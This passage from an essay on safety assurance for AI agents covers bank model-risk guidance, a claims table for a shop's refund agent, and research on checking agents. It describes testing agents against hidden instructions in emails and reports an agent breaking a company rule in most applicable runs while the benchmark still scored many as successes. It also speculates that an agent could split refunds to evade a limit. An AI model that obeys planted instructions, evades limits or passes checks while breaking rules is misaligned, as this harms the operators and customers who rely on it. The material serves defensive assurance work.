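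| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex ones, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how much it changes |
| Models that matter little | Less extensive management | Often enough to list them and watch for changes |

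Under the new guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not complying. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the model risk booklet from the agency's handbook for examiners.

Dropping the yearly review could reduce box-ticking, because reviewers no longer have to write a report on a minor, unchanged model. It also lets banks spend more effort on models that change every month. But a fixed date protects reviewers from managers who want to delay a review, and a bank that skips an inconvenient review can now say that its timing is risk-based.

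The 2026 guidance also accepts that a bank may use a model before finishing validation because of an "urgent business need". The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. This exception is sensible when a market changes suddenly, but JPMorgan's investment office would also have called its need for a new VaR model urgent. The exception is safest when someone outside the business unit that wants the model decides what counts as urgent.

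The new definition leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify because it applied statistical theory, but the mistake was in a single line of arithmetic. A bank that takes the definition too literally could examine the theory carefully without checking the arithmetic in the spreadsheet.

### What banks have to do about AI agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, they add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly said in May that she expected other risk management practices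 to support the adoption of such AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

In April the regulators also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but it does not appear to have come out by early December. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had already started asking about AI. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

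On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. Its 16 components include permitted use, human oversight, testing and vendor risk. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has handed over, rather than how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. On that view, the refund agent deserves attention because it can send money.

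The framework creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many will probably assess themselves anyway, because they can learn from it what an examiner might ask. A bank could show the examiner a private certificate for its agent, but would still have to explain why that certificate covers the bank's own use.

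Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt them to outputs that vary and to models that vendors keep updating. Outcomes analysis is the easiest to carry over, since a bank can compare an agent's payments with the amounts owed. Conceptual soundness is harder to establish, because nobody can fully explain why a language model should read a complaint correctly.

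SR 26-2 offers some help with that problem, even though agents are outside its scope. Where theory is of little use, it suggests comparing the model with other models or using methods that reveal what influences its output. It also expects banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that bought a refund agent could give 500 past requests to the agent, a rival product and an experienced employee, then have someone from outside the refunds team investigate every disagreement. That person would also need the authority to keep the agent switched off until someone had fixed any faults the investigation found.

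## How can checks and argument be combined for one agent?

The shop can join its checklist to its safety argument by writing one entry for each claim. The entry names the hazard that the claim answers, a check, and the reason why passing the check supports the claim. No standard prescribes this layout, which is the author's synthesis of methods from older industries. The entry for the limit on refunds per order might look like this:

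```yaml
claim: Without staff approval, the agent pays at most $200 on one order
hazard: The agent pays too much in total, though each payment looks fine
check: Send a $200 refund, then a one-cent refund on the same order
level: 4
reason: Every refund goes through this tool, which adds up earlier ones first
defeater: Another tool gives away money outside the total
reopen-if: new tool, changed refund tool, or an unapproved order above $200
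```

Writing down the reason, or warrant, can expose a bad check. To support this claim with the old test, in which the tool rejects a single refund of $200.01, someone would have to write that a limit on one refund also limits the total for an order, which is false.

The shop then compares its checks with its claims. It drops any check that supports no claim, such as a yearly form on which staff confirm that they have read the AI policy. If an insurer still demands the form, the shop keeps it but stops counting it as evidence of safety. A useful check may also support a claim that the shop hasn't listed. For example, a log of the agent's actions prevents none of the hazards, but the shop needs it to work out what happened after an incident, so it should keep the log and add the claim that it can investigate incidents. A claim without a check stays on the list as a visible gap.

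### The refund agent's claims

The earlier safety argument left out honest customers, so the top claim now has two parts: wrongful refunds cost the shop at most $1,000 a day, and the agent refuses at most 3% of valid requests. In the table, level 3 means a program reads the live system, and level 4 means someone tests whether the safeguard works. An event "reopens" a claim if, after the event, the shop can't rely on the claim until a person has reviewed it.

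| Hazard | Claim | Check | Level | Main defeater | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much in total | Without staff approval, the agent pays at most $200 on one order | A tester requests $200 and then one cent, and also sends two requests at once | 4 | Another tool gives away money outside the total | A new tool, a changed refund tool, or an unapproved order above $200 |
| Too much in total | The agent pays at most $5,000 a day | A program reads the live cap, and a tester requests $200 when the total is $4,900 | 3 and 4 | The cap misses payments still in progress | A changed cap program, or a bank statement above $5,000 |
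| Wrong person | This affects at most one order a day | Testers replay 3,000 past requests and add some from impostors | 4 | Victims may take weeks to complain | A new model or prompt, or two wrong payments in a day |
| Hidden instructions | The agent obeys them on at most one order a day | An outsider sends 1,000 hostile emails, half of them new to the vendor | 4 | Criminals invent new tricks | A new model, prompt, tool or type of attachment, a successful attack, or 90 days without a test |
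| Refunds the shop doesn't owe | This affects at most three orders a day | Staff recheck every refund from one random day each week | 4 | Staff misread the returns policy the same way | A new model, prompt or policy, or four such orders in a day |
| Honest customers lose out | The agent refuses at most 3% of valid requests | Testers replay 2,000 valid requests | 4 | The sample leaves out customers who gave up | A new model, prompt or policy, or a rise in complaints |
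| Private details leak | The agent never tells one customer about another's order | None | – | – | Open until someone writes a test |

With the order limit in place, the earlier sum of five orders at $200 each now holds.

The order limit and the daily cap are ordinary code, so they still hold when the model changes. The claims about wrong payments, hidden instructions and refusals need to be checked again. While testers repeat those checks, the shop can lower the daily cap to $1,000 and send every refusal to staff. Its losses then stay within the limit in the top claim even if every refund is wrong, but staff handle more requests for a week or two. A change plan approved in advance could include this temporary cap.

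### A trial on 456 customer-service runs

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, tried a similar ledger on 456 recorded runs in which an AI agent helped simulated customers of a phone company. The ledger marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Huang added one checking method at a time and counted the runs in which at least one method had found a problem:

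| Method added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | The wrong final result | 231 |
| A rule checker | Breaches of 19 company rules | 391 |
| A check of the agent's grounds | Actions that the agent's own findings don't support | 401 |
| An early-warning program | Runs that resemble earlier failures | 407 |

One rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data. The agent followed it in all 181 runs where it applied. But in one of them, the agent saw that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told them they had plenty left, and then charged them $2 for another gigabyte. A refund agent could likewise look up every order, as its checklist requires, and ignore what it finds.

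Another rule forbade the agent to restore a phone line after seeing that the contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. Huang then passed the 30 recorded requests through a gate, a program that blocks forbidden actions before they happen, and the gate rejected all of them. The gate guarantees that the agent follows the rule, provided that every request goes through the gate and the gate keeps a record of what the agent has seen. This guarantee doesn't cover the same agent without the gate, and the ledger has separate entries for the two.

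Huang stopped the agent after a refusal, so the trial can't show what it would have tried next. The refund agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the refund. A gate can block a wrong payment but can't make the agent pay an honest customer, so the claim about refusals needs its own test.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang doesn't count them as compliant, because the methods would miss any failure they weren't designed to detect. The methods were simplified stand-ins for published tools, and the agent ran on a model from early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. The trial is better evidence that different checks find different failures.

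### What software can check about an argument

Once the claims are in a fixed format, a program can check the argument's structure. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes that a language model draft the argument and an ordinary program accept or reject it. The program applies five tests:

- Every claim links to evidence, or is marked as an assumption that a person must approve.
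- The evidence comes from a permitted source.
- All the required sub-claims are present.
- No two claims contradict each other, unless the argument records the conflict.
- For every part that AI wrote, there is a record of the model, the prompt, the sources and any human edits.

The paper offers worked examples and guarantees that follow from the design, but reports no experiment. The main guarantee is that no claim enters the official record without evidence or a label that marks it as an assumption. This is useful but modest, because the program would still accept the claim about hidden instructions if someone linked it to a test of the order limit.

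| Software can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|
| Every claim has evidence | The evidence is relevant to the claim |
| The test used the current model, prompt and tools | The test resembles real use |
| Every listed hazard has a claim | No hazard is missing from the list |
| Someone approved each assumption | The assumptions are reasonable |

Other tools have similar limits. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), software for reviewing assurance cases typically focuses on structure and gives limited help with content and evidence.

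Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* uses software to calculate the safety properties of a whole system from those of its parts. Each property has a machine-readable record with a value, the measurement method, the conditions and a hash of the component it describes. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it.

The demonstration uses a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80% to 8,000 with an accuracy of 95%, and the software calculates the new accuracy as (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 92%. This is correct if both percentages are the share of documents that are accurate.

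Other combination rules are harder to defend. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking the lower score and calls this conservative. But the models might fail on different inputs, so both could be right in as few as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 40% of cases. If the system needs them to agree, its score could be as low as 0.4. Software can apply either rule and won't flag a poor choice, so a person has to check the choice of rule as part of the argument.

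Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept with illustrative values, so it shows how the records fit together but not whether they make a system safer. For questions that measurement can't settle, Zhao proposes a signed expert review, which the deployment software could require alongside the automated results.

### Claims tied to live measurements

A dynamic safety case attaches live measurements to its claims, as UL 4600 does for autonomous vehicles. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Denney, Pai and Habli. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai used the idea to revise the risk assessment for an aircraft that taxis by itself. Lee and colleagues describe Cârlan and co-workers' version for frontier AI, which links claims to live metrics and partly automates revision of the safety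 case.

In Zhao's example, a monitor checks a sample of 1,000 chatbot answers and detects that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The software alerts engineers at 3% and restores the previous version of the chatbot above 4%. Such thresholds can trigger false alarms. If the true rate stayed at 2%, about 2% of samples would still reach 3% by chance, so a team that sampled daily could expect a false alarm about every seven weeks.

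Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried to turn live results into a measure of confidence. They start from *r* successes and *s* violations and divide confidence into three parts:

- Belief in the claim: *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- Disbelief: *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- Uncertainty: 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Suppose the refund agent stays within its loss limit on 29 of 30 days. Belief is 29/32, or 0.91, disbelief is 0.03 and uncertainty is 0.06. Uncertainty shrinks with more data. The method then adds a penalty, so that a violation immediately lowers belief by more than the count alone would, while periods without violations raise it slowly. Herd and colleagues chose this over standard Bayesian updating to respond quickly to danger. The method works well as an alarm, but the shop shouldn't read the result as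 the probability that the claim is true.

The method was tested in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones. Belief in the safety claim fell when the software missed cones, then slowly recovered. The shop shouldn't let a claim recover that way. If two payments went to the wrong people because of a fault in how the agent matches orders, ten days without another wrong payment don't fix the fault. A measurement can reopen a claim automatically, but a person should decide when to rely on the claim again.

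The simulator also had the position of every cone, whereas the shop may not hear about a wrong payment for three weeks. The shop therefore needs an early indicator as well as a count of complaints. The number of requests that the order limit rejects would be a good one, because a sudden rise suggests that the agent or a customer is trying to split refunds.

Researchers differ on what should happen when a claim fails. Zhao's software automatically restores an older version, while *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases for robots and autonomous systems, holds that the live evaluation should report but never take control. The right answer depends on whether stopping is safe. The shop can stop its agent automatically because staff can take over the refunds, but a vehicle can't safely switch off in traffic.

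### Can one layer of safeguards be enough?

Live measurements mostly reveal harm after it has begun, so the shop also needs safeguards that act before then. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that a single layer of safeguards can't be enough, because the necessary information arrives in stages. Before a care robot moves, software can compare its plan with the rules. Once the robot has looked around, software can check whether conditions allow the plan. Software can check that the robot isn't about to hit someone only while it is moving.

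Huang, who also co-wrote the position paper, gives a short proof of the point about information. If two situations look identical to a checker but call for different answers, the checker must get one of them wrong. Suppose two customers each ask for $180 back on the same kind of jacket, and only one jacket is torn. The refund tool receives the same amount and the same kind of order in both cases, so no limit inside it can distinguish the requests, and someone has to look at the jackets.

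Some agents may not need all three layers. The third layer controls physical movement, and the refund agent doesn't move. A single program could examine the request, the returns policy and the order history together just before payment. That would be early enough, because reading an email or an order moves no money. The position paper replies that such a program contains several layers with hidden boundaries, which makes the three-layer claim true almost by definition. Keeping the parts separate is still useful, because a tester can then find out which one failed.

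The paper reports no experiments, and part of its mathematics is wrong. It gives four formulas for the chance that the robot passes all three layers safely. The simplest, the sum of doubts, is correct: if the layers hold 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the robot is safe at least 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 77% of the time. A second formula is supposed to give a better lower limit, but in the paper's example it gives 83.0%, which is above the exact figure of 82.6%.

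Huang's trial supports the weaker conclusion that the shop should choose safeguards by what each one can detect. The rule checker flagged 95 runs that the other methods missed, and each of the others found five to seven that nothing else did. The order limit checks amounts, a member of staff can look at the photograph of the jacket, and a weekly comparison with the payment firm's records shows what actually left the account.

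### Assurance cases written by AI

Keeping all these claims current takes work, and some researchers want AI to do it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that agents may change too fast for people to maintain assurance cases by hand.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to document the security of products with digital elements. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that searches a company's documents and writes an assurance case for a requirement of the Act. In a test on a small company's wildfire monitoring system, the agent produced 70 assurance cases for seven requirements, and 307 of the 356 pieces of evidence (86%) referred to a source document.

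That percentage measures whether someone can trace the evidence, which the researchers distinguish from whether the evidence is correct. The 49 items without a source may be just as useful, because a small company can use them to find gaps in its documentation before an auditor does.

The researchers also trained a second model on the generated cases to judge whether one statement in an assurance case supports another. They tested it on 24 pairs of statements from an independent auditor's records for the same product, and it judged 21 correctly (88%). A version trained on the few real audit records available scored 54%. Because the test was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% runs from about 69% to 96%.

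The product's owner, who co-wrote the paper, then rated the model's explanations. The most accurate version averaged 3.06 out of 5, and the owner agreed that its answers were technically correct in only 42% of the cases rated. A language model also rated the explanations. It gave another model's explanations 3.27, while the owner gave them 1.94. A company that used AI both to write and to review its assurance cases could easily approve explanations that an expert would reject.

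### Does cheap argument bring back box-ticking?

If buyers treat a well-written safety argument as evidence, that evidence will probably weaken as arguments become easier to generate. When an argument took an engineer three months to write, buyers could at least infer that someone had spent three months on the problem. If any vendor can generate one in an afternoon, careful and careless vendors will both have one, and its likelihood ratio will fall towards 1, as with the policy document.

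Reviewing cases doesn't get faster at the same rate as generating them. At one hour each, 70 generated cases take a reviewer almost two working weeks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that assurance cases of hundreds of pages can already lead reviewers to focus on presentation instead of content.

Using AI to draft arguments easily has benefits too. The small company in the wildfire study had no compliance department, and without AI such a company may have no argument at all. AI can also look for flaws in an argument as easily as it writes one. The shop could ask a model for 50 ways in which the daily cap might fail and have an engineer investigate the five most plausible. Investigating a false alarm takes an hour, but a false reassurance in the argument could do much more harm.

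The shop can therefore let AI draft the text while requiring evidence that a text generator can't supply, such as the payment firm's records or an outside tester's results. It can also ask the vendor's engineer to explain, without consulting the document, why two simultaneous requests can't exceed the order limit. A poor answer should have consequences, as with effective challenge at banks.

### How much argument does an agent need?

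Several recent proposals sort agents by risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases the risk level on autonomy, reversibility and how far harm could spread. Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a fully autonomous agent with a tested way to stop safely may be less risky than one that relies on an unreliable human to step in.

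The scale below is the author's synthesis, and nobody has tested it. It uses three questions:

- Stakes: How much could the agent cost the operator or anyone else before someone stops it?
- Reversibility: Can the operator undo the harm?
- Novelty: Has anyone run a similar agent long enough to know how it fails?

An agent's worst checklist answer should determine how much effort goes into its safety argument, because an average can hide that answer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and keeps the highest score as well as the average. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only 1.17.

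| Worst answer | Argument | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, easy to undo, familiar kind of agent | One page with the hazards and why the limits contain them | A short checklist and a program that reads the agent's permissions |
| Moderate loss, partly reversible, or some new features | A table of claims like the refund agent's | Outside tests, repeated after changes, and a few live measurements |
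| Severe or irreversible harm, or no relevant experience | A full safety case, with a challenger who can block release | All of the above, a hard limit outside the model, and the two-legged approach from nuclear power |

An agent might sort the shop's incoming email into folders for staff. If it can't send, delete or pay anything, the worst likely outcome is that an urgent complaint waits a day in the wrong folder. The safety argument fits in a paragraph, and its main check is a program that confirms each night that the agent still has permission only to move messages. A 40-page safety case would waste time the shop could spend on the refund agent.

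An agent might pay a manufacturer's suppliers by bank transfer, up to $2 million a day. A criminal could email it new bank details in a supplier's name, and the manufacturer might never recover the money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* holds that detecting problems afterwards isn't enough when the harm is irreversible and larger than a company can accept. In those cases, it says, the agent must either lack permission to take the action or pass it to a separate system with its own authorisation.

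The manufacturer could let the agent prepare transfers and have a separate program release them only to bank accounts already on file. To add an account, an employee would phone the supplier on a number from an old contract. The safety case would have to cover the program, the phone call and anyone who can bypass them. An independent team would attack the whole arrangement before the first payment.

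The safeguard also reduces how much the manufacturer has to prove about the model, since a fooled agent can no longer send money to a new account by itself. The shop can likewise reduce how much it has to prove by lowering its agent's daily cap. If a problem could go unnoticed for a week, the shop could lose $35,000 with a daily cap of $5,000, but only $3,500 with a cap of $500. A small shop that can't afford an outside tester can start with the lower cap and raise it as evidence accumulates.
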